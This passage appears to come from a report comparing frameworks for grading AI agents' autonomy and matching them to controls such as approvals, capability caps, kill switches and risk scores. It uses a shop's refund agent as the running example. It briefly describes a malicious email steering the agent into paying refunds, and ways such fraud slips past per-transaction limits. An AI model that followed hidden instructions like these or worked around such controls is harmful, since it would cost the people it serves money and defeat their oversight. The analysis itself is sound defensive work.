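A month after AWS published the matrix, Ken Huang, co-chair of a Cloud Security Alliance working group on AI safety, raised the problem of the combined scale on the Alliance's blog. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes two refinements.

One proposed change is to rename Scope 1 from "No Agency" to "Read-Only Limited Agency". An agent that can only read still chooses which sources to search and how to combine the results, and it may expose personal data or combine harmless pieces of information into something sensitive. The new name is more accurate, but it doesn't change any agent's classification.

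The other is to replace the four scopes with a grid of nine cells. The rows separate agents by whether they read, write, or do both. The columns measure autonomy: low if people approve most or all decisions, medium if they approve only high-risk operations, and high if they review actions afterwards. (Huang calls this axis "agency level" but says it corresponds to what AWS calls autonomy.) Each row and column has a value from 1 to 3, and a cell's risk score is its row value multiplied by its column value.

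| | Low autonomy | Medium autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Scores of 1 or 2 call for standard controls, scores of 3 or 4 for enhanced monitoring, and a score of 6 for advanced security and approval from company leaders. For a score of 9, Huang wants a second AI system to monitor the agent.

The grid includes agents that AWS's scopes cannot describe. Huang gives the example of a fraud detector that analyses millions of transactions a day on its own initiative but can only flag them for people to review. It has high autonomy but read-only access, so the main danger is that somebody uses it to harvest data. He therefore limits it to 100,000 queries an hour and sets an alert for any session that touches more than 50,000 customer records. He bases these controls on what the agent can do, and someone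 given only a general label such as "Scope 4" would not know to choose them.

The server administrator's agent also fits clearly in the grid, as read and write with low autonomy. But it scores 3, the same as the fraud detector, although Huang argues that autonomous readers and supervised writers pose fundamentally different risks. A company that kept only the score would lose the distinction the grid was built to make.

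The refund agent has medium autonomy and a score of 6 on the grid, because it reads and writes, and staff approve only its large payments. Being started by an incoming email does not put it in the top column, since one of Huang's medium-autonomy examples, an agent that manages server configurations, also starts some of its work by itself.

That score would not change if the shop raised its limit from $200 to $5,000. An agent that could reconfigure every server in a bank, and asked for approval only on the riskiest changes, would also get a 6. Huang's rows distinguish reading from writing, but don't account for how many systems an agent can reach or how much is at stake in them. He also tells companies to consider the business impact of errors and the sensitivity of the data, but neither affects the score.

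The same gap weakens one of his better rules, never to increase autonomy and capabilities at the same time. The shop could raise the refund limit and add a tool for changing delivery addresses on the same afternoon, and the rule would not apply because the agent would stay in the same cell.

Assessors could also disagree about the rows. Huang classes the configuration agent as write-only, with a score of 4, although it has to read configurations to detect drift from their intended settings. An assessor who took the label literally would class it as read and write, with a score of 6. Huang fixes the main structural fault in AWS's scopes by separating the axes, but his vertical axis is too coarse to represent an agent's action space.

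### How Amazon uses the matrix now

Amazon's later publications treat the matrix largely as a scale of autonomy. The advice to NIST describes it as a way to match the rigour of controls to a system's "autonomy level", without mentioning agency. Medgyessy gives each scope a risk rating, from lowest to highest.

*Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision*, a 2026 AWS post for US federal agencies, summarizes the control table in one line per scope. Existing controls are enough at Scope 1. Scope 2 adds approval steps and tighter permissions, Scope 3 adds content filters, threat detection and tracing of actions to users, and Scope 4 requires the full set of controls, with continuous evaluation. The agent's basic access role, network isolation and encryption stay the same regardless of its autonomy.

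AWS's detailed instructions on human approval classify actions instead of agents. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of AWS's design guidance for agents, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead while operators are notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from the same guidance, lists financial transactions and external communications among the operations that need stricter approval. It mentions the matrix only as one approach to adapt. It also recommends that fixed rules make the final decision about an action's risk, because a malicious email could cause a language model to classify a payment as harmless.

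Under this guidance, the refund agent could read orders freely but would need approval for every refund and every email, which would make it a Scope 2 agent. The shop could give standing approval for a narrow pattern, such as refunds below $50 on orders that its warehouse has marked as returned. But for high-risk operations, AWS would either rule out standing approval or have someone reconfirm it at set intervals. This guidance is more useful to the shop than a scope number because it covers what to do about each of the agent's three tools.

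Amazon has a commercial interest in these controls because it sells services that implement them. Medgyessy lists AWS products for identity, logging and most of the other dimensions, and recommends AWS consultants for the remaining gaps. But the original control table lists no products, and a company could implement the controls with another supplier's tools.

Amazon's interest would matter more if the scheme became a standard. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) reviewed the more than 80 substantive comments that NIST received on agent security, including Amazon's. They warn that a standard built around one architecture favours firms whose products already match it, and that even a voluntary NIST standard may become compulsory in practice through lawsuits, procurement and insurance. They do not currently consider capture by one company a major problem, because the comments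 came from firms in many parts of the industry.

Amazon also profits when customers give agents more freedom. On December 1, 2026, it introduced AWS Greenlight, now in preview, for companies that want their agents to act without waiting for human approval. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that customers define rules for an agent and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent will stay within them. Millward (2026) writes in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the service also checks the rules for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action.

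Rules that hold in every case improve on testing an agent in a few scenarios, but the customer still has to choose the right rule. Even a correct proof that the refund agent never pays more than $200 at a time wouldn't prevent the fifty fraudulent refunds, because each one is within that limit.

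## The Cloud Security Alliance's six levels and limits by capability

AWS's scopes combine an agent's autonomy and its action space in one number. The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that published Huang's grid on its blog, separates the two. It assigns each agent a level based on its autonomy, and the highest level allowed depends on what the agent can do.

Reavis published the levels in January 2026 to invite discussion, and wrote that he was unsure whether the idea was worth developing. The limits come from version 2.0 of a control framework that the Alliance released in March 2026. The Alliance labels this framework unofficial, AI-assisted research, so a company that follows it cannot claim to meet an Alliance standard.

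Reavis estimates that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification and decide case by case how much autonomy to allow. He bases this on conversations and industry surveys and gives no figures. Many companies may be unable to assign levels to some of their agents because they don't know those agents exist. According to TechIntelPro, an Alliance survey found that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see the agents they had.

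### Who decides and who acts

Reavis defines each level by who makes the decision and who carries it out.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | A person | A person | A chatbot that answers questions |
| 1, assisted | A person, one action at a time | The agent | A coding assistant that shows the developer each command before running it |
| 2, supervised | A person, one plan or batch at a time | The agent | An agent that reorganises a program's code after a developer approves the plan |
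| 3, conditional | The agent within set boundaries, a person beyond them | The agent | An agent that approves expenses up to $1,000 |
| 4, high autonomy | The agent, across a broad scope, while people watch for anomalies | The agent | An agent that monitors security and repairs problems itself |
| 5, full autonomy | The agent, which may also set its own goals | The agent | None that Reavis considers suitable for companies today |

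The agent does the work at every level from 1 upwards. Beforehand, a person approves each action at Level 1, a plan at Level 2 and a set of boundaries at Level 3. At Level 4, people mostly intervene after something looks wrong.

AWS has no equivalent of Level 2, because approving a plan falls between approving each change (its Scope 2) and only starting the agent (its Scope 3). A developer who approves a plan to reorganise code may authorise dozens of edits at once, which saves time but makes the plan's wording important. A plan to "tidy up the payment code", for example, doesn't specify whether the agent may delete a test that no longer passes.

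At Level 3, the boundaries can limit the type of action (changing configuration files but not deleting them), the systems involved (development but not production) or the amount of money. Reavis acknowledges that the risk at this level depends heavily on these choices. A Level 3 agent can be quite safe if its boundaries are narrow and strongly enforced, but it can leave the company badly exposed if they are loose.

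The line between Levels 3 and 4 is also unclear. Reavis reserves Level 4 for agents with a broad scope and no narrow boundaries, but every agent has some boundary, even if it is only the set of systems it can access with its password. Two assessors could disagree about whether an agent that may do anything within one department's cloud account belongs at Level 3 or Level 4.

### Controls and sign-off

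The controls in the January proposal accumulate around whatever the person has agreed to.

| Level | Main controls | Who authorises deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gate that holds every proposed action until a person approves it | The business owner |
| 2 | Checks that the agent keeps to the approved plan; progress monitoring; ways to pause, cancel and return to an earlier checkpoint | A manager and the security team |
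| 3 | Boundaries written so that software can check them; blocking of actions outside them; referral of unclear cases to people; logs of the agent's decisions | A formal review board |
| 4 | Continuous monitoring; detection of unusual behaviour; a kill switch; logs that attribute every action | Executives, who document that they accept the risk |

The March framework likewise adds controls at each of Levels 1 to 4. At Level 4, it requires a kill switch that works within one minute. This limits how long a faulty agent can keep running after someone decides to stop it, but not how much it can do in that time. An agent that paid a $199 refund every two seconds would pay out $5,970 in a minute. Any refunds it wrongly paid before anyone noticed would add to that loss, so monitoring matters at least as much as the kill switch.

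Reavis insists that software must enforce the boundaries. A policy that confines an agent to development systems is meaningless, in his view, if nothing stops the agent from reaching production. At Level 1, the approval gate enforces the boundaries. At Level 3, software compares each proposed action with the boundaries, then allows it, blocks and logs it, or sends it to a person.

He also wants the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains, to supply the rest. Agents at lower levels might need only basic security and data protection, while those at higher levels would add controls for the model itself, incident response and business continuity. Each level would then have its own control baseline, but the January text does not list which controls belong to which level.

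Giving an agent more autonomy requires sign-off from more senior people, so that anyone who wants it must make the case to people who can be held to account for the decision. Reviews also become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4.

But the sign-off depends on the agent's autonomy, which may not match the stakes. The agent that reads files to diagnose faults works unsupervised across a broad scope, so it could be Level 4 and need an executive's signature and weekly reviews. The agent with administrator rights on live servers needs approval for each command, which makes it Level 1. A business owner alone could authorise it and review it a year later.

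### Caps on what an agent may do alone

Reavis wrote that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and it is only one of four factors in the Alliance's risk score. He therefore sketched a table combining autonomy levels with capabilities. An agent that handles money would need approval for each transaction at Level 1, limits on each batch at Level 2, and limits on amounts and vendors at Level 3. An agent that runs code would need a sandbox, limits on computing resources and checks on its output at every level. He asked whether any agent should have Level 4 autonomy over payments, physical systems or actions that could cause irreversible harm, and left the answer to each organisation.

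The March framework answers with a maximum level for each capability.

| Capability | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 4 |
| Financial transactions | 2 |
| Code execution | 1 to 2 |
| Irreversible actions | 1 |

These caps suit the two agents above better than sign-off by autonomy does. The file reader may work alone, while the server agent must still ask before it runs anything irreversible. A company could also apply the caps without agreeing on an overall risk rating, since it only needs to know what the agent's tools can do.

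The cap on payments is stricter than Reavis's January sketch, which allowed Level 3 agents to spend money within limits. If approving an expense counts as a financial transaction, his own example of a Level 3 agent now exceeds the cap. The drawback of a cap based on the type of action is that it applies to small sums as well as large ones. An agent that pays $3 parking tickets and one that pays million-dollar invoices are both limited to Level 2, although the worst mistake the first could make in a day may cost less than the time spent approving its payments.

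An agent with read-only access should also sometimes have less freedom than Level 4 allows, because it may still reveal what it has read. A company would need something like Huang's query limits even where the cap permits Level 4.

### Undoing the action and undoing the harm

The cap for irreversible actions depends on whether "irreversible" means that the technical change can't be undone (action reversibility) or that the resulting harm can't be undone (consequence reversibility). The March framework illustrates the difference with a leaked credential, such as a password or access key.

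Suppose an agent mistakenly publishes a company's database key on a public web page. An employee deletes the page ten minutes later, so the action was reversible. But anyone who copied the key before then still has it. The company can cancel the key to stop further use, but it cannot retrieve customer records that a thief has already downloaded.

This is why the framework bases its controls on consequence reversibility. If the company had considered only whether the action could be reversed, it might have let the agent publish pages freely and relied on restoring the previous version after a mistake. Level 2's checkpoints provide this kind of protection, which works well for a botched edit to a program that nobody has used yet but doesn't help with a stolen key. The agent needs a control that acts before publication, such as a scan for credentials or a person's approval.

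An irreversible action can also do harm that is easily repaired. Nobody can unsend an email, but if a confirmation merely misspells a customer's name, an apology is enough. Read literally, a cap of Level 1 for irreversible actions would require a person to approve every outgoing email. If the cap depended on consequences instead, it would exempt routine confirmations and cover the publication of the key. This reading fits the framework's reasoning better, though a cautious company might still choose the literal one because it is easier to apply.

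Reversibility is easier to assess than consequences because engineers can test it by performing the action on a copy of the system and trying to restore the original state. Consequences depend on events outside the system, such as who saw a page containing a leaked key, how quickly they acted and what the key gave them access to. Assessors have to predict these events, and even careful assessors may disagree. Separating reversibility from consequences improves the choice of controls but makes the classification harder to reproduce.

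### Why a new tool counts as more autonomy

The March framework treats installing a tool as raising an agent's autonomy. In IMDA's terms, a tool enlarges only the action space.

Counting a new tool as an increase in autonomy still makes sense, because the agent then has to go back to the people who authorised it. Suppose a review board approves a Level 3 agent that reads sales figures and drafts summaries, and a month later an employee connects it to the company's email account. Nobody has changed its approval settings, but the agent now decides by itself whom to write to and what to tell them, and the board never considered those decisions.

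The rule is especially useful where users can add a tool with a single click, as they sometimes can with the open-source agent OpenClaw. It would also apply to the shop's tool for changing delivery addresses, which Huang's rule would not cover.

But a rule about tools does not cover every change that matters. The shop could raise its refund limit from $200 to $5,000 without installing anything. The rule also leaves the agent's level unclear, since an agent that was Level 3 before it got an email tool still fits the definition of Level 3 afterwards. It makes more sense to use the rule to trigger a new review than to calculate a new level.

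### The caps and current practice

The caps are hardest to apply to coding agents because running code is most of what they do. Under a cap of Level 1 to 2, a person must approve each command or a plan that covers the commands.

Many users don't work that way. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026), research that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that experienced users ran its coding agent, Claude Code, in auto-approve mode more than 40% of the time, and that the agent worked alone for up to 45 minutes. Such a session could count as Level 2 if the user first read and agreed to a detailed plan. If the user only typed "fix the login bug", the agent chooses the commands itself, which puts it at Level 3 or above.

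The figure describes the habits of one product's experienced users, so it cannot show whether the cap is too strict or the users too relaxed. The answer depends largely on where the code runs. A mistaken command may waste a few minutes in a sandbox with no network connection but could take a business offline if run on a live server. A company that enforced the cap equally in both places would lose a lot of useful work in the sandbox for little extra safety.

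The framework is also inconsistent about code execution, which it caps at Level 1 to 2 but lists controls for at Level 4. One company could treat the cap as a default that it may exceed if it applies the Level 4 controls. Another could treat the cap as firm and ignore those controls. The first company would then allow a coding agent that the second forbids, even though both followed the same document.

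The main evidence offered for the framework is a claim that its controls would likely have prevented ten incidents. The framework's writers made this judgement in hindsight, knowing how each incident had happened. A reviewer at the time would not have known which of many proposed actions was the harmful one. Requiring approval for every action would in theory prevent almost any accident, but only if the approver noticed the problem.

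A count of past incidents also leaves out the harmless work that the same controls would have delayed. A better test would have separate assessors classify a set of agents in advance, then compare incidents and delays at companies that applied the caps with those at companies that did not. It could also show whether a few measures, such as sandboxes and spending limits, would have worked as well without the levels.

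### One level or several

Among the questions at the end of his proposal, Reavis asked whether six levels were too many. He suggested that three might do: human-controlled, bounded autonomy and broad autonomy. The March caps make that simplification harder because they allow payments at Level 2 but irreversible actions only at Level 1. A single "human-controlled" level would probably erase the difference between approving a batch and approving each action.

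He also asked what an audit of an agent's level would involve. The lower levels are easier to check. At Level 1, an auditor could compare the log of executed actions with the log of approvals and look for actions that were never approved. At Level 3, the auditor could have the agent attempt something outside its boundaries and see whether the software blocks it. Level 4 relies on people and monitoring software to notice problems, so the auditor would have to stage one and time the response.

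Reavis left open whether different industries need different scales and how the levels would fit regulations such as the EU AI Act. The most important question in practice is whether an agent should have a single level, since it might deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. He also suggested that an agent's level could change with circumstances, for example dropping from 3 to 1 during a security incident.

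According to TechIntelPro's report on the Alliance survey, only 13% of organisations reported fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks autonomously and have people review riskier actions. Assigning a single level to an agent in that second group would either overstate its freedom in risky work or understate its freedom in routine work.

The Security Autonomy Matrix, by security specialist Lenny Zeltser, is a table in which each row describes a workflow, such as removing phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. For each workflow, the company sets separate autonomy levels for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The phishing agent might search mailboxes by itself but need a person's approval to delete anything permanently.

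The rest of the row records who answers for the agent's actions, where a person can approve or reverse them, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. The matrix has five levels:

- L0: a person does everything.
- L1: the agent advises, and a person acts.
- L2: the agent acts after a person approves each action.
- L3: the agent acts alone within limits.
- L4: the agent acts alone, and people audit it afterwards.

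The matrix's level numbers do not match the Alliance's. L2 in the matrix corresponds to the Alliance's Level 1, and the matrix has no level for approving a whole plan. A company that used both would have to convert the Alliance's caps to the matrix's levels before entering them in a row.

As Zeltser describes the matrix, an agent earns autonomy through its track record, can lose it, and holds it only until a set date. The phishing agent could start at L2 and move up after a good record, then move back down if it removed two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change of model or version also reopens the decision, because the agent earned its autonomy under the old one. If nobody renews the autonomy by the set date, the agent again needs approval for any action it was taking alone. Reavis's weekly and annual reviews have no such default, so an agent would keep its autonomy if a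 review never took place.

Reversibility is treated differently in the matrix than in the March framework. A change is ordinary writing if the agent can restore the previous state itself, and deletion if restoring it requires a saved copy. Granting a stranger access to a database is therefore writing, because the agent can withdraw the access. Whatever the stranger did in the meantime goes in the column for remaining harm. This classification is easier to reproduce than one based on consequences, but the protection depends on someone filling in that column well and setting the level accordingly.

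Separate levels also need software that can enforce them. An email system might let an agent read messages but hold its deletions for approval, though few products currently offer such a split. If neither the product nor a manual check can enforce the chosen level, the company is supposed to lower it to one it can enforce. The values in the matrix's sample rows are invented, so they illustrate the method but don't test it.

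### The refund agent

The refund agent is Level 3 on the Alliance's scale because, like Reavis's expense agent, it acts alone up to a set amount. Paying small refunds on its own therefore exceeds the March cap, which allows financial transactions only up to Level 2.

Approving the whole refund process when installing the agent is not enough to place the shop's agent at Level 2. If it were, almost any Level 3 agent would qualify and the cap would restrict almost nothing. Reavis's description of Level 2 gives some support to treating that approval as approval of a plan, because one of his examples is an agent that works through a set of customer requests after a person approves the workflow. But that set is finite and a person can review it before approving, while the shop's inbox receives new requests from strangers every day.

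To comply, the shop could have the agent collect the day's claims and ask an employee to approve the list. An employee who sees the fifty fraudulent claims for $199 on one page, with a total of $9,950 at the bottom, is much more likely to notice the fraud than one who sees a single claim. But honest customers would wait up to a day for their money.

The cap for irreversible actions could require a stricter level. If the shop can't recover a refund once a customer has withdrawn the money, each payment arguably belongs at Level 1 and needs its own approval. An employee would then see the fifty claims one at a time, and because each would look unremarkable, the stricter level might catch less of this fraud than the looser one.

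The agent's row in the matrix would include three of the five kinds of action. The matrix also has a rule that if an agent reads text from outsiders, any kind of action whose mistakes are serious or hard to undo should require either approval or tighter limits. The shop could therefore make the following choices.

| Kind of action | Now | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looks up any order alone | Looks up only the orders of the customer who wrote |
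| Spending | Pays refunds of up to $200 alone | Needs approval for each refund, or gets a daily limit on the total |
| Sending | Emails customers alone | Needs approval for each email, or writes only to the address on the order |

A daily limit would leave the agent at Level 3 on the Alliance's scale, which is still above the cap on financial transactions. But with a $1,000 limit, the shop would lose at most $995 in a day to the fifty fraudulent emails, because the sixth refund would have to wait for an employee.

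## Risk scores that multiply autonomy by permissions and impact

The Alliance's cap on payments treats a $3 parking ticket and a million-dollar invoice alike. A risk score can take the stakes into account. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), published two months before Reavis proposed his six levels, assessors rate a system on four factors and multiply the ratings:

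Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Assessors first ask what the worst outcome would be if the system made a mistake or someone misused it. They do not estimate how likely that outcome is. The Alliance reasons that threats keep changing, while the damage a failure could do stays much the same.

### The four ratings

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality: how much the company depends on the system | Convenience features | Affects customers or staff, but has workable fallbacks | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
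| Autonomy: how far it acts without approval | Only recommends | Takes bounded actions under approvals, rate limits or policies | Chains tools, calls outside services, starts jobs or other agents |
| Permission: what it can read, change and delegate | Narrow, read-only access to non-sensitive data | Targeted changes, or reading sensitive data under strict separation | Changes production systems or policies, or acts under other identities |
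| Impact: the most harm one incident could plausibly do | Contained and easy to reverse | No description | Spreads widely and is hard to reverse |

Impact covers stolen or corrupted data, disabled systems, bad decisions repeated at scale, and damage to knowledge or models that other agents rely on.

The Cloud Security Alliance calls the scale "five-point" but prints only three values: 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. In one of its two examples, a tool that suggests marketing content gets a 1 on every factor and scores 1. In the other, an agent that can change access policies on live systems scores 48, but its printed ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3 multiply to 54. No four ratings on the printed scale multiply to 48. The same score appeared two weeks earlier in the Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the paper. A longer scale could produce 48, for instance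 as 4 × 3 × 2 × 2, so the score may be left over from an earlier draft.

The Alliance sorts systems into Low, Medium and High tiers, but the web edition of its paper has no numerical boundaries between them. A secondary source, the web page *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, describes ratings from 1 to 4 and defines Low as a score of 1 to 6, Medium as 7 to 24 and High as 25 or more. On that scale, 31 of the 256 possible combinations of ratings are Low, 105 are Medium and 120 are High. If a company used the same boundaries with the printed three-point scale, the share of combinations in the High tier would drop from 47% to 19%, so two companies can't compare tiers unless they use the same scale.

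### From a tier to a set of controls

The tier determines how much of the AI Controls Matrix a company should apply. The matrix contains 243 control objectives, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026).

| Tier | Share of the catalogue | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A core subset | AI governance policy, basic data protection, access control, rules on acceptable use |
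| Medium | Most controls | The above, plus attack tests on the model, logging and monitoring, incident plans for AI, checks for bias |
| High | All relevant controls | The above, plus independent audits at least once a year, fixed limits on actions, a kill switch, a fallback if the system fails |

The Alliance says on its web page that the assessment maps "directly" to the catalogue, but the paper only outlines how an organisation could match the two. In a hypothetical example, a company tells a regulator that it applied 150 controls to a Medium system and the whole catalogue to a High one, but the Alliance does not list the 150. In places the Alliance also seems unsure what its own catalogue covers, writing that the incident management domain "likely addresses" AI-specific procedures.

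The Alliance compares its tiers to FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, which has a baseline set of controls for each impact level. The Alliance's tiers have no such baselines, so two companies could both rate an agent Medium and then protect it quite differently. The Alliance tells companies to document why they left out any control on a Medium or High system, so a company that applied 150 controls would have to explain about 90 omissions. An auditor could then question the company's choices, but the explanations would not establish which choices were right.

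### The refund agent's score

One of the Alliance's Medium examples closely resembles the refund agent. It is a shop's chatbot that answers customers and issues refunds under preset rules. A mistake could lose money or annoy a customer, but it would not threaten the business.

The arithmetic can give the same answer. Suppose an assessor uses the four-point scale and rates the shop's agent as follows:

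- Criticality is 2, because staff could process refunds by hand if the agent failed.
- Autonomy is 3, because the agent pays refunds alone but only within a limit.
- Permission is 2, because it can change things only by paying refunds and sending emails.
- Impact is 2, because fraud could cost the shop thousands of dollars but would not close it.

The score is 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24, the highest in the Medium tier. A colleague might rate autonomy as 4, since nobody starts the agent or approves its small refunds. The score would then be 32, and the agent would move to High, where every relevant control applies. Raising any other rating by one step would also move it to High. Many systems could be this close to the boundary, because 28 of the 256 possible combinations of ratings give a score of 24, more than give any other score.

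The Alliance's descriptions leave room for even larger disagreements. On the printed three-point scale, a lenient assessor could rate the agent medium on everything, which gives 16. A strict assessor could rate it 3, 3, 3 and 2, because the Alliance raises criticality for systems involved in payments and the agent chains tools and changes production records. Those ratings give 54, the same product as the printed ratings for the agent that rewrites access policies.

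The score does respond to some changes that don't affect an agent's autonomy level. If the shop raised its limit from $200 to $5,000, the first assessor would probably raise impact to 3, which would increase the score to 36 and move the agent into the High tier. A daily limit on total refunds might lower impact to 1 and halve the score to 12. The Alliance mentions rate limits as one reason for a low impact rating. It also asks companies to rescore a system at renewal and after any significant change.

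Lowering the score this way can also lead someone to remove a control that the low score depends on. If staff approved every refund and the shop kept its daily limit, the ratings might be 2, 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 4. The agent would then be Low, and the suggested controls for that tier don't include spending limits. Someone who later saw only the tier might remove the limit as unnecessary. The Alliance partly guards against this by asking for records of the reasoning and for evidence that the controls are in use. A shop should go further and treat the limit as a condition of the low score.

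### Multiplying ranks

The ratings are ranks, so an autonomy rating of 4 means more autonomy than a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Multiplying the ratings treats them as measured amounts and gives each step a size that nobody chose. Moving from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while moving from 3 to 4 adds only a third. The score therefore rises by a larger proportion when an adviser is allowed to take a few bounded actions than when the last limits are removed from an agent that already acts alone.

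Different labels could reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose both have criticality and impact ratings of 2. The first is rated 3 for both autonomy and permission, so it scores 36. The second is rated 4 for autonomy and 2 for permission, so it scores 32. If the Alliance had labelled the top step of autonomy 5 instead of 4, the second system would score 40 and rank above the first, although neither system had changed. Risk analysts have long made this objection to risk matrices, the grids that combine a rank for likelihood with a rank for severity.

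Very different systems can also share a score. An agent allowed to do anything inside a disposable test system might get 1 for criticality, 4 for autonomy, 4 for permission and 1 for impact, for a score of 16. A hospital tool that recommends drug doses from a patient's weight and age but cannot change any record might get 4, 1, 1 and 4, which is also 16. Both are rated Medium, although the Alliance's own list of high-risk systems includes AI that recommends medication doses. Any system with the lowest rating on two factors can score at most 16, however many people it could harm, which is a serious fault in a method that starts from the worst case.

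The factors also overlap. The Alliance defines impact as the possible harm "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", and it lowers the autonomy rating when tools have narrow permissions. Restricting one tool could therefore lower three ratings at once, reducing the score from, for example, 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* notes that multiplying risk scores assumes the factors are independent, which they may not be.

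Defenders of these scores usually argue that a rough ranking is enough for a company with hundreds of agents to decide which to review first. They are partly right, because if one system rates at least as high as another on every factor, relabelling the scale can't reverse their order. The marketing tool and the agent that rewrites access policies, for example, are in the right order under any sensible formula. The Alliance also tells companies to keep the four separate ratings, since two vendors with the same score can pose quite different risks.

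*AgentRiskBOM* reports a small test of how much such rankings depend on the formula. Two scoring programs with different weights rated the same 13 agents. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be identical order, but they gave only 46% of the agents the same label on a five-label scale. The rankings are similar enough to decide which agents to review first, but the label agreement is much too low if the label determines which controls an agent gets. Both programs worked from the same descriptions, so the test leaves out disagreements between human assessors.

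### OWASP's score for a single flaw

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes software security guidance, scores each flaw in an agent separately with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The security company Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

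The calculation starts with the flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. It then adds an "uplift" for the agent's characteristics:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include autonomy, tools, lasting memory, contact with other agents and the agent's ability to modify itself. For autonomy, 0 means that a person approves every action, 0.5 means that the agent acts alone only in non-critical or sealed-off settings, and 1 means that it acts alone in production or critical systems. The threat multiplier ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already exploit, with a default of 0.97. The mitigation factor ranges from 1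 for weak or missing protection down to 0.67 for strong, tested protection. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report data.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The ten factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding this to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, which is High. OWASP concludes that in such cases the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

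Autonomy affects the score far less here than in the Alliance's formula, where raising it from the lowest to the highest of four ratings quadruples the score. Changing autonomy from 0 to 1 would add 0.77 points in OWASP's example, but only 0.06 for a flaw that already has a CVSS score of 9.4. Because the ten factors have equal weight, permission to act alone in production counts only as much as memory that lasts between sessions.

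OWASP acknowledges that its scores are not measurements on an even scale. It tells users not to average them and to ignore differences within a severity band, so 9.4 and 9.7 are both Critical. But OWASP itself averages ranks when it divides the sum of ten factors by ten. The bands also do little to separate OWASP's ten worked examples, of which three are High and seven are Critical. The examples' CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0, partly because every example assumes no effective protection.

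For the refund agent, the obvious flaw is that an email with hidden instructions could make it pay a refund. Suppose an assessor gives this a CVSS score of 5.0 and rates the factors as follows:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Pays real refunds alone |
| Natural language control | 1 | The text of an email determines which tools it uses |
| Tools | 0.5 | Can make changes, but only through a few tools |
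| Context | 0.5 | Uses a narrow set of order records |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | May treat similar emails differently, within limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Its logs explain only some decisions |
| The other four | 0 | No lasting memory, changing identity, other agents or self-modification |

The sum is 4.0 and the uplift is 5 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.94. Without counting any protection, the score is 6.9, just below the High band, which starts at 7.0. An assessor who gave context a 1 would get 7.2. Requiring approval for every refund would change autonomy to 0 but lower the score only to 6.5, even though alert staff could then stop the attack completely. If tests showed that the approvals worked and the assessor also counted them as strong protection, the score would drop to 4.3.

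OWASP proposes that a committee use these scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. The class would then determine how much testing and oversight the agent needs. OWASP does not attach a fixed set of controls to the scores.

The project is also working on a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers determine how to respond to a flaw. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has published a draft with three impact levels for agents. A "copilot" needs human oversight and may not run code, a "specialist" has significant autonomy within one domain, and a "prime mover" can direct other systems. The refund agent would be a specialist, as would many far more dangerous agents, but the assessor wouldn't have to justify a precise numerical score.

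### Rules instead of a total

*AgentRiskBOM* also includes a risk score, but it derives controls from separate rules. Its inventory gives each tool a risk tier up to T5 and each agent an autonomy level.

| What the inventory shows | Controls that follow |
|---|---|
| High autonomy and a tool in tier T4 or T5 | Least privilege, human approval, emergency stop, tamper-resistant logs |
| Lasting memory of sensitive data | Limits on retention, logs of what the agent retrieves, redaction, access control |
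| Communication with outsiders | Approval before sending, a list of permitted domains |

The first rule joins two facts with "and", so nobody has to decide how much autonomy counts the same as a given amount of tool power. It wouldn't apply to the agent that reads files on its own, if reading counts as a low tier. It also wouldn't apply to the agent with administrator rights on live servers, because a person approves each command. That agent badly needs least privilege, so another rule would have to cover its broad access.

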